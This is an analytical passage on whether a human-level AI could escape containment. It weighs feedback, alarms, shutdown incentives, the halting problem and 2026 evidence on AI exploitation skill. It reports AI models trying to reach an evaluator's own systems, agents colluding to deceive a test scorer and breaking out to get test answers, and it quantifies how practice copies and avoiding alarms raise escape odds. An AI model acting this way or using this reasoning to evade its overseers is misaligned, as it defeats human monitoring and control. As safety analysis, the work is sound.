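Evolutionary search works when a design that is slightly closer to success gets a slightly higher score. Thompson's experiment is direct evidence of this. His earlier attempts failed when he scored designs only on whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between "off" and "on". He succeeded after he made the scoring sensitive to small improvements, so the search's success depended on a human working out a helpful way to score designs.

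People who build barriers have no reason to tell an attacker which steps it got right. Suppose getting past a barrier takes ten steps in the right order, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. If the attacker learns immediately whether each choice was correct, it needs 5.5 tries per step on average, or 55 in total. If it learns nothing until all ten choices are right, it has to try about five billion of the 10^10 possible combinations on average.

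| When the attacker gets feedback | Average number of tries | Time at one try per second |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 55 | 55 seconds |
| After step 5 and step 10 | About 100,000 | 28 hours |
| After step 10 only | About 5 billion | 158 years |
| After step 10 only, but knowledge rules out eight options at each step | About 512 | Under 9 minutes |

A single piece of feedback halfway through reduces 158 years to 28 hours. Faster tries also help, but less, since an attacker without feedback would still need about 58 days at a thousand tries per second. At the same speed, a barrier with twenty such steps and no feedback would take more than a billion years.

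The last row of the table shows the effect of intelligence. An attacker that understands the barrier well enough to rule out eight of the ten options at each of the ten steps has only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations left, so it doesn't need feedback along the way. Blind search can't rule out options in advance. The evolutionary cases therefore don't show that blind search can get past a barrier that gives no feedback until many correct steps have been taken, which is the kind a careful engineer would try to build.

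Alarms make understanding even more valuable. Suppose the attacker gets feedback after every step, but each wrong try has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attempt for good. An attacker that guesses among ten options at each step now succeeds only about 1.4% of the time, while one that can narrow each step to two options succeeds about 60% of the time. In a real case, one of the AI Security Institute's tests had a set-up error that made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems through an outside service. The attempt triggered a security alert and failed.

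Unlike a ten-step lock with no feedback, most real barriers give an attacker some sign of progress. Software usually reports errors because its legitimate users need to know what went wrong. In the layered container that Babcock and colleagues propose, an attacker can often tell that it has made progress, because it can reach an outer layer only after breaking an inner one. They therefore combine the layers with intrusion detection, in the hope that developers will shut the AGI down before it can use what it has gained.

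Attackers can also share feedback, so when one finds that an approach fails, the others needn't try it. Faisal reports that before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Exploits by current models are also getting longer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites several sources that found that exploits now involve more steps and more complex ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in to a network is the most impressive example, since the model had to find its own route. However, an attacker in a network can check whether it has gained access to each new machine. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that a current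 model can complete a long chain of steps when it can confirm its progress, but weaker evidence that it could get past a barrier that gives no feedback until the end.

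## Understanding a restraint and defeating it

An attacker that understands a barrier can rule out most of the wrong ways past it before trying any. Understanding a restraint is still quite different from defeating it. Most people understand roughly how a padlock works, but very few can open one without the key. So even if a sufficiently intelligent system would understand every way in which people could restrain it, it would not necessarily get free. "Sufficiently intelligent" might also just mean intelligent enough to understand its restraints. In that case, the claim that such a system would understand them is true by definition and doesn't help in judging whether a human-level system qualifies.

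### Six steps to an escape

For a system to escape deliberately, all of these have to be true:

1. It knows that it is under restraint.
2. It knows how the restraint works.
3. It knows of a flaw in the restraint.
4. It has the means to use the flaw.
5. It has a reason to use it.
6. Nobody stops it in time.

Recognizing the restraint is probably the easiest part of defeating it. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which describes sandboxes and safety tests, and a blocked connection is a fairly strong hint that a restraint is in place. Operators could try to hide the restraint behind a convincing imitation of the outside world, but a single wrong detail might reveal the deception.

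A system could also learn a good deal about how its restraint works, because much of the software in ordinary sandboxes is open source and researchers publish their plans for containing AI. Operators can still keep some details secret, such as what their monitors look for, so a system might know how such containers work in general without knowing much about its own.

A system that understands how a restraint works may still not know of a flaw in it. The restraint may have flaws that the system lacks the skill to find, or it may have none, as with a good cipher or perhaps a small program that engineers have proved correct. Even if the system finds a flaw, it may be unable to exploit it because that requires a network connection it doesn't have, more computing power than it can get, or a hand to unplug a cable.

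The operators may also step in before it finishes, perhaps because an alert has gone off, as one did at the AI Security Institute. Stepping in is much harder once a system is running on machines its operators don't control.

If each step has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. This kind of calculation is easy to abuse, since almost any event looks improbable once it is split into enough steps. It also covers only one kind of escape. Ofria's self-copying programs got past his test with no knowledge of it, so the steps about knowledge didn't apply. A system could also escape this way if it found an opening by accident while doing its job.

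### The coffee machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known argument that an intelligent machine would understand at least one of its restraints. Conitzer quotes the passage, from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in the 2026 conference paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Russell imagines a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. If the machine is intelligent enough, it will understand that it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, so it will also make it an objective to disable the off-switch. Russell thinks the same would be true of a machine trying to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

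The machine doesn't need to be very intelligent to understand that it can't finish a task if it is stopped halfway. A young child understands this about an errand, so a human-level system almost certainly would too. If "sufficiently intelligent" requires only this much understanding, the machine in Russell's story easily qualifies.

The machine in the story knows that people can stop it and has a reason to prevent them, but the story doesn't give it a way to do so. Its switch might be on the wall of a room it can't enter, or its owner might be standing next to the switch. The machine could have the objective of disabling the switch and never succeed.

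### The prison built by five-year-olds

In Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, warns that a sufficiently smart AI might understand its constraints better than the people who made them. He compares its position to "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds", which suggests that the AI would defeat those constraints.

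Tallinn was talking about a superintelligent AI, and the image depends on that. The prison's builders are far less intelligent than the prisoner, and they can't see gaps that would be obvious to anyone with sight. A system only as able as its keepers has no such advantage in intelligence. Its position is more like waking up in a prison built by competent adults, who have had years to plan it and can come back to fix their mistakes.

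A human-level AI might still notice a flaw in its container that none of its keepers would. Its abilities could be uneven, for example, making it much better than they are at reading code. But the keepers may see more than the system does, because they know what is outside the container and can read its logs, while it knows only what they let in. Even if the two sides have equal general ability, which one sees more depends on the container and the people running it.

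Even Tallinn's original prisoner might have trouble escaping if the children had good materials. An adult can't walk through a locked steel door, even if a child locked it, so the children's lack of intelligence might not matter much.

Another remark from the same profile fits a human-level system better. When a dinner companion objected that an AI would need a body to take over, Tallinn replied that he could do plenty of harm himself from a basement, provided it had an internet connection. Tallinn is a talented programmer, not a superintelligence, and his claim is quite believable, largely because the connection supplies the means that the coffee machine lacked.

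### A cipher whose design is public

Cryptography has the clearest examples of restraints that an attacker can understand completely and still not defeat. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security should depend only on the key, a secret value that its users can easily change.

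The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, follows this principle. Anyone can read its full specification. Its most common form uses a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. An attacker who can only guess will on average have to try half of them, which takes about 5.4 trillion years at 10^18 guesses a second. An attacker who guessed a million times faster would still need more than five million years.

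The designers of AES presumably understand it as well as anyone, but they can't read messages that strangers encrypt with it. Intelligence helps against a cipher only if it leads to a shortcut, and there may not be one. In the ten-step barrier, knowledge ruled out eight of the ten options at each step, whereas understanding the design of a good cipher rules out almost none of the possible keys.

But the calculation assumes that guessing is the best available attack, which nobody has proved for AES. People trust the cipher because many capable attackers have failed to find a practical shortcut since the US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2001.

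A container is also harder to secure than a message, because it needs an opening and depends on ordinary software and people as well as mathematics. An attacker facing a perfect cipher can still try to steal the key. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had earlier found vulnerabilities in several widely used cryptographic libraries. These came from programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms, not from faults in the algorithms. A contained system would do well to look for such mistakes before attacking the mathematics.

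### What AI found in 2026

The assumption that nobody will find a shortcut became harder to defend in 2026, when AI systems began to find weaknesses in the mathematics as well. Some of these results matter much more than others.

| Target | What the AI work found | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128, all 10 rounds | No attack | None |
| AES-128 cut to 7 rounds | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones | None |
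| HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | An attack that halves the effective key size | None, since nobody had deployed it |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, cut from 24 rounds to 13 | A practical attack that takes under an hour on a desktop computer | None known |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards meant to resist quantum computers | New methods of attack for a future quantum computer | No immediate threat |
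| Some cryptography that protects the internet, reportedly a weaker form of elliptic-curve cryptography | A weakness in the mathematics | Severity not public |

AES encrypts a message by repeating the same operation in rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved on the best attacks against a version with 7 of the full 10 rounds. The attack is still impractical because the attacker must first get the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1.3 million years at 10^18 messages a second. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) judged the result no threat to AES and suggested that the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more.

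Mythos had more success with HAWK, which is also a good example of finding a flaw without gaining the means to exploit it. The scheme had survived two years and two rounds of expert review before the model found the weakness in about 60 hours of work. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. For the larger versions, which people might have used, the attack remains impractical, so even someone who knew it in full couldn't recover a key.

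*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, points out that the model attacked HAWK by applying known tools more thoroughly than people had, without fundamentally new mathematics. The cryptographer expects ciphers like AES to hold up fairly well against such attacks because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle. The cryptographer is less confident about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Public-key systems need neat mathematical structures, and too few people have studied these for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

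Events in December bore out this worry. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public, and did not name the algorithms. But they moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a similar warning from the US National Security Agency about systems now in use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't say which systems it means.

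*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) is the best public account so far, and it relays a New York Times report. According to the newspaper's sources, the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method that protects web browsing, messaging and banking. The discovery is separate from four papers that Anthropic published a few days earlier about standards meant to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of those papers describes new attacks for a quantum computer that doesn't yet exist, while the other three support the standards' security.

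No public result breaks full AES or the new post-quantum standards in practice. But the design of elliptic-curve cryptography has been public since the 1980s, and if the reports are right, it had a weakness that went unnoticed for decades until people used AI systems to study it. Kerckhoffs's principle still holds, since publishing a sound design does no harm. However, a design can be unsound even if clever people have understood it for a long time without breaking it.

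The AES work also bears on how developers test for inability. Mythos at first refused to engage with the problem because it considered progress impossible. An Anthropic researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for new ideas, after which it found one within days. A tester who had stopped at the first refusal would have badly underestimated the model. Checking the result was also slow. Nobody can run an attack that large to see if it works, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

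### Whether a system would want to escape

Russell's argument gives a reason, independent of any particular goal, why a system with the knowledge and means to defeat a restraint might use them. Many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Just as money is useful to people with all sorts of plans, staying switched on is useful to a machine with almost any plan.

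Even very limited programs can avoid being stopped if their goal rewards it. Popular Science describes a program that Tom Murphy VII wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Conitzer cites a study of game-playing agents that sought out unfamiliar situations. Dying only sent the agents back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar.

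Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire for power. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes. He sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and thinks the goal comes from elsewhere. In his view, evolution gave some men a taste for domination, but intelligence doesn't require it. On whether an AI would disable its safeguards, he asks why it would want to.

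Pinker is right that goals and intelligence are separate, but Russell agrees. Someone gave the coffee machine the goal of fetching coffee, and it has no desire to dominate. Disabling the switch is a new means to its goal, as Pinker's definition of intelligence would lead one to expect. His objection works well against stories in which machines become ambitious as they become clever, but to apply it to the coffee machine, he needs a further reason to think that the assigned goal would not make resistance worthwhile.

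There sometimes is such a reason, because resisting has costs. Suppose finishing the task is worth *V* to the machine, and being switched off first is worth nothing. If it leaves the switch alone, someone will use the switch with probability *p*. If it tries to disable the switch, someone will catch it and shut it down with probability *q*, and the attempt costs *c* in time and effort either way. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*V*, and trying to disable it is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *c*. The attempt is worthwhile only if

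(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

If a coffee machine has a 1% chance of being switched off and a 20% chance of being caught if it tries to prevent that, it should just fetch the coffee. If its owner has announced that it will be scrapped at noon, the chance of being switched off might be 95%, and the same 20% risk could be well worth taking. Most goals give a machine a reason to prefer staying on, but whether it has a good reason to resist being switched off depends on its situation. Good monitoring makes the machine more likely to be caught, which weakens its motive to resist as well as its chance of success. This protection shrinks as the machine gets better at avoiding notice.

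Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, attacks a different part of the calculation. He was replying to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who worried that a machine built to switch itself off might put it off because of some small doubt, since switching off by mistake would cost it so much. Tyler answers that the cost is under the designers' control. They can set the value of being off so that it always equals the value the machine expects from staying on. If *W* is the value of being off, the condition for resisting becomes

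(*p* − *q*)(*V* − *W*) > *c*.

When *W* equals *V*, the left side is zero, so resisting is never worth the effort. Tallinn described the same condition to Popular Science when he said that an AI would have to place equal value on a world in which it exists and one in which it doesn't.

This refutes the claim that every possible goal gives a machine a motive to resist. Tyler also lists several ways the plan could go wrong. A machine may have set up other machines to do parts of its job, and they could carry on after it stops. A machine that has to be "off" might destroy itself to make sure it is, with harmful side effects. Tyler suggests that designers make the machine count its helpers as part of itself and wind down its activities before anyone switches it off. He also expects owners to be reluctant to switch off such useful machines.

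A more basic difficulty is that developers of current language models can't simply set *W*, although Tyler assumes engineers can give a system whatever values they choose. Developers train a model and then try to find out what it learned. Conitzer observes that a model trained to complete every objective might, when told to shut down, finish its other work first. Training could also produce a system that appears to accept shutdown during tests but behaves differently elsewhere.

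Russell helped to develop another approach, in which a machine is uncertain what people want and treats their decision to switch it off as evidence that it ought to be off. The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that such a machine might still not defer to people, for instance because it doesn't value what it could learn from them. Conitzer adds that any such scheme depends on people judging correctly when to use the switch and then using it.

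Conitzer's own proposal goes further and makes *W* greater than *V*, so that the system's main goal is to be shut down. The system sits inside two nested sandboxes, with an off-button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers is enough to escape it. For example, if they fear that the system might gain free access to the web, they can set up a website that shuts it down when it visits. A dangerously strong system switches itself off, while one too weak to reach the button works on its secondary goal of being helpful.

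Such a system has odd incentives of its own. In the condition above, when *W* is greater than *V*, getting caught becomes attractive, so a system that couldn't reach the button might misbehave until its alarmed operators shut it down. Conitzer worries about other extreme routes, such as a system that changes a great deal in the world to make its shutdown more certain. He shows informally that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI under four assumptions:

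- every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to open the inner sandbox;
- developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger;
- that system does press the button at once;
- developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions strong. The last may be the least realistic, because a company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

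None of this work shows that a system would have no reason to get past other kinds of barrier. Even a system indifferent to being switched off could break out to get the answers to a test, as OpenAI's models did.

### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use a theorem about computation to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. This argument looks much stronger because it doesn't depend on the machine's motives.

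Their proof builds on the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually finish, and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input. The usual proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses the procedure to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text, and does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs for ever if the procedure predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the procedure predicts that it will run for ever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so the procedure can't exist.

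Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do harm. They take an arbitrary program *T* with an input *I*, and build a larger program that runs *T* on *I* and then harms people if *T* finishes. Running *T* is harmless because *T* has no contact with the outside world, so the larger program does harm if and only if *T* finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a program would do harm could therefore also tell whether *T* finishes, for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved is impossible.

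The proof is correct, but the paper's title claims much more than the proof establishes. The theorem leaves open whether people can judge particular programs, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. A checker could sort programs into "harmless", "harmful" and "can't tell", and run only the first group. It would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Such a checker doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires allowing every harmless program, but it would satisfy most people worried about an escape.

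The theorem also doesn't depend on intelligence. The larger program in the proof may be very stupid, and the same argument applies to spreadsheets and web browsers. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. That doubt may be reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem.

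More importantly for containment, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes that the program can already do harm, because its language includes at least one operation that harms people. A container is meant to remove such operations, or at least make them hard to reach. The theorem is about predicting what a program will do with the powers it has, so it can't show that a given program will acquire powers its container denies it.

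Engineers can therefore try to prove something about the container without predicting the program inside it. For example, they might prove that a sandbox lets out only short text messages, whatever program it is running. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that today's proof techniques work only on very restricted programs, which exclude a general AI but might include a small sandbox. Such a proof would still not cover how the messages affect the people who read them.

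## Whether a machine could find the flaws that engineers find

Few sandboxes in everyday use come with any security proof, and engineers regularly break some of them for prize money at public contests. These contests are evidence for the first premise of the equal-ability argument, that human engineers find ways past barriers that other capable engineers built to stop them.

### Breaking barriers on stage

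The best-known contest is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, which is part of the security company TrendAI. The organisers announce a list of products and prizes. Contestants look for flaws beforehand, then have a limited time on stage to make their attack work. To earn a full prize, they need zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the product's maker doesn't yet know about.

Contestants in Berlin won $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days in May 2026 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026), up from $1,078,750 for 28 a year earlier (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025). The next contest, in Ireland in October, produced 98 zero-days, and one team there won $300,000 after taking over a Google Pixel 10 phone (Gibson, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, 2026).

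Several of the Berlin targets were barriers meant to keep one program, page or user away from everything else. Not all the prizes were for breaking containment, though. One Irish prize went to a team that took over an office printer and played the video game Doom on its screen.

| Barrier | What it should prevent | Results in Berlin, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi | One virtual machine interfering with others on the same computer | One success ($200,000), one failure |
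| Microsoft Edge's sandbox | A web page reaching the rest of the computer | One success ($175,000) |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Software in a container reaching the computer that hosts it | Two successes ($50,000 and $25,000), one failure |
| Windows 11 user permissions | An ordinary user taking full control | Five successes ($7,500 to $30,000) |
| Red Hat Linux user permissions | The same | Four successes ($5,000 to $20,000), one failure, one withdrawal |
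| Firefox and Safari | A web page taking over the part of the browser that displays it | No successes, two failures, three withdrawals |

Cloud companies rely on products like ESXi to isolate customers who don't trust each other, so its makers had strong reason to make it secure. But the Firefox and Safari entries were more limited, because those contestants only had to take over a process inside the browser's sandbox, and none of them got out of the sandbox.

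Childs lists 49 entries over the three days, of which 36 worked, eight failed and five were withdrawn. This 73% success rate is very weak evidence of how hard the products are to break, because people enter when they think they already have a way in. Suppose 200 researchers each spend a month on a product, five find a promising flaw, and four of those five succeed on stage. The contest's success rate is 80%, but only 2% of the researchers get in. The 195 who found nothing are unlikely to write about their attempts.

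The 2% figure is compatible with the first premise, which requires only that engineers find ways past barriers, and four of them did. The figure matters more to someone guarding a single AI system, who wants to know how likely one attacker of that ability is to succeed.

Contestants can also choose which product to attack, while a contained system has to get past the particular barrier around it. Suppose each of ten products has a 30% chance of containing a flaw that a certain engineer could find and exploit. If these chances are independent and the engineer can try every product, the chance of success with at least one is 97%. An equally able system contained by just one of the products has a 30% chance.

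The contests give some evidence that finding a flaw doesn't depend on an insight only one person could have. Ten of the 36 successful Berlin entries used at least one flaw that somebody already knew about. Some of those contestants may have taken a hint from earlier work, but different people apparently keep finding the same flaws.

The premise is therefore true if it means that some engineers get past some barriers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* reports that vendors get 90 days to fix a flaw before the contest's organisers make it public, so even a successful exploit works only for a limited time.

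### Whether a machine has the skill

The next step in the argument is that engineers find flaws using general mental ability, learned knowledge and some access to the barrier, and that a human-level AI could have about as much of each. At the start of 2026, it was still reasonable to doubt that AI systems had the ability. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at spotting flaws but almost never managed to build a working exploit by itself.

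Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was much better at this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asking the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Over a few weeks it identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

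The most famous was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not break into it. Over about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total, the model found this flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so making many attempts was part of the method.

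Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, a later model, did so 181 times. However, Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so the 181 exploits are evidence that the model can take over a program, not that it can escape a sandbox. They also report that the model wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and did escape two layers of sandbox.

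Mythos Preview's failures are just as relevant to containment. It found many flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't use any of them to break in, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it already had an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine, combining flaws to gain full control. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines apart, which is the target most like a container for an AI, but it couldn't produce a working exploit for that flaw.

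Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. They add that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities rely on known kinds of flaw rather than inventing new techniques. Both observations support the claim that this work requires only general ability and learned knowledge. They also suggest that a developer who builds a model to excel at programming will, even unintentionally, make it excel at finding flaws.

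Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie were more cautious, complaining in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports, but Anthropic hadn't said how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. Independent researchers had found that when similar models catch nearly every real flaw, they also report flaws in correct code.

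This is a fair complaint about the evidence, and a high rate of false alarms would be a nuisance to a company that has to check every report. It would matter less to an attacker who can test each idea and discard the ones that fail. False alarms would seriously hinder a contained system only if testing them was slow or likely to attract attention.

Schneier and Lie also expect such models to do worse on software unlike their training data, such as the code in medical devices. An operator might therefore prefer an unusual, custom-built container to a popular one, though fewer people will have looked for flaws in it. Their last objection is that the security company Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models. That is a reason to be less impressed by Mythos Preview, but not a reason to think that AI systems in general lack the skill.

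The same improvement looked less dramatic in an outside test, in which the AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Small improvements can have large effects when every step has to work, so a gap of 16 to 22 may matter more than it seems to beside one of 2 to 181. If a system gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, it completes the whole series in about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step, it completes the series in about 27%. An operator who has watched a system fail repeatedly may therefore get little warning before a slightly better one succeeds.

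### Turning a known flaw into a break-in

*ExploitGym* uses 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities to test whether AI agents can exploit a flaw they already know about. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the program's source code, a description of one flaw, and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to run unauthorized code, and had to retrieve a secret to prove it had done so. It could reset its target to a clean state whenever an attempt went wrong.

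With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17% of the total) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). No other model solved more than 54. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45, GPT-5.5 on 21, and Opus 4.6, which had solved 15, on none. These defences, which the software industry has used for years, therefore stopped most of the successful attacks by the best models of May 2026.

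Even so, the scores may understate what the models could do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the first two. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than its predecessor partly because it often stopped early after judging the flaw useless.

Wang and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success only if the agent used the flaw it had been given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times in total, 69 by another route, and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times, 90 by another route. When they took another route, it was usually because the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally the agent concluded that its assigned flaw was hopeless and started searching for a new one, as a human attacker would.

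Newer models have done better on related tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's benchmark for testing whether AI models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels apparently don't match what is difficult for a model. The elite challenges are still a limit. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model got everything right on ExploitBench, an easier public benchmark with a similar name.

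OpenAI classes the model's cyber capability as "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Given this rating, OpenAI can hardly assume that the model is too limited to exploit its environment.

### The Zero Energy test

In most of these tests, people chose the flaw or built one in for the model to find. Nobody had chosen or planted a flaw in Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

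Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, but if the runs were independent, it implies with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least about 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The models' cyber safeguards were off, which suits a test of what the models could do, because safeguards can make a model decline an attack it is able to carry out. The result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

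The other two conditions matter more. No security team was watching the network, so the models didn't have to avoid detection. A set-up error also gave them more access at the start than the institute intended. Real operators make mistakes like that, and a contained system might benefit from one, but these runs don't show how the models would have done without it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously and advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

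Zero Energy also partly addresses the worry about choosing a target, because the models had to attack the network in front of them, as a prisoner would. But a company network has many parts, and an attacker can pick the weakest, while a small sandbox offers far less choice.

Together, these results are strong evidence that a human-level general AI would have the skill to find serious flaws, since the models that found them are still weaker than people at much open-ended work. A general AI could conceivably match people at most things and still be very bad at security, but it would also have to be a poor programmer, and developers aren't trying to build an AI that programs poorly.

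### What a contained system has to work with

The engineers had advantages besides skill. A contest team can take a product home, study it for months and break it as often as it likes. The testers gave the models many of the same advantages because they wanted to find out how much the models could do. A system in a strict container might have almost none of these advantages.

| Resource | Contest team | Models in the tests | System in a strict container |
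|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the target | The product itself, and often its source code | Source code, for Mythos Preview and in ExploitGym | What it remembers from training |
| Tools | Whatever the team wants | Ability to write and run code, often with debugging tools | None, if it can only answer in text |
| A copy to practise on | Yes | Yes, in ExploitGym, with resets on request | No |
| Time | Months | Two hours per task in ExploitGym, over five hours in Zero Energy | Until the operators end the session |
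| Feedback | Full | Full or nearly full | Whatever the container reveals |
| Colleagues | Teammates and other people's published work | Parallel copies, in the Mythos Preview tests | None |
| Cost of a failed attempt | None before the contest | None | Possibly an alarm and a shutdown |

The practice copy may be the most valuable item. Suppose an attack needs 200 failed tries before it works, and each failure on the real barrier has a 1% chance of alerting the operators. An attacker without a copy has about a 13% chance of getting through all 200 unnoticed. An attacker with a copy can fail there and then use the finished attack once on the real barrier, with a 99% chance of going unnoticed.

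The tests on simulated networks provide the least evidence about this. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its networks have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The tests therefore can't show whether a model that does very well in them would still do well if it had to avoid detection.

Carlini and colleagues' procedure illustrates the difference between the two positions. Mythos Preview searched for flaws from inside a container, but its target was a program in the same container, which it could run, crash and restart. It could not have experimented as freely on the container itself, because crashing the container might have ended its session or led someone to investigate.

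Operators can therefore weaken a system a great deal without making it less intelligent, but a system needs most of the things in the table to do useful work. A programming assistant needs to read source code, run programs and see the error messages. For a long job, it also needs hours or days and somewhere to keep notes. Its owners may assign several copies to a big project and let them share results. If the project involves the kind of software its own container uses, the system may even have a legitimate reason to build a copy of the container and test it until it fails.

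The same model, with the same ability, might be given either of two jobs. In one, it answers typed questions, can't run code, and forgets everything when the conversation ends. In the other, it spends a week improving a company's software with a full set of programming tools. The equal-ability argument is weak in the first job, at least for attacks on software rather than on the person reading the answers, because the model has so little of what the engineers had. In the second job, it has nearly everything they had, except perhaps the freedom to fail unnoticed.

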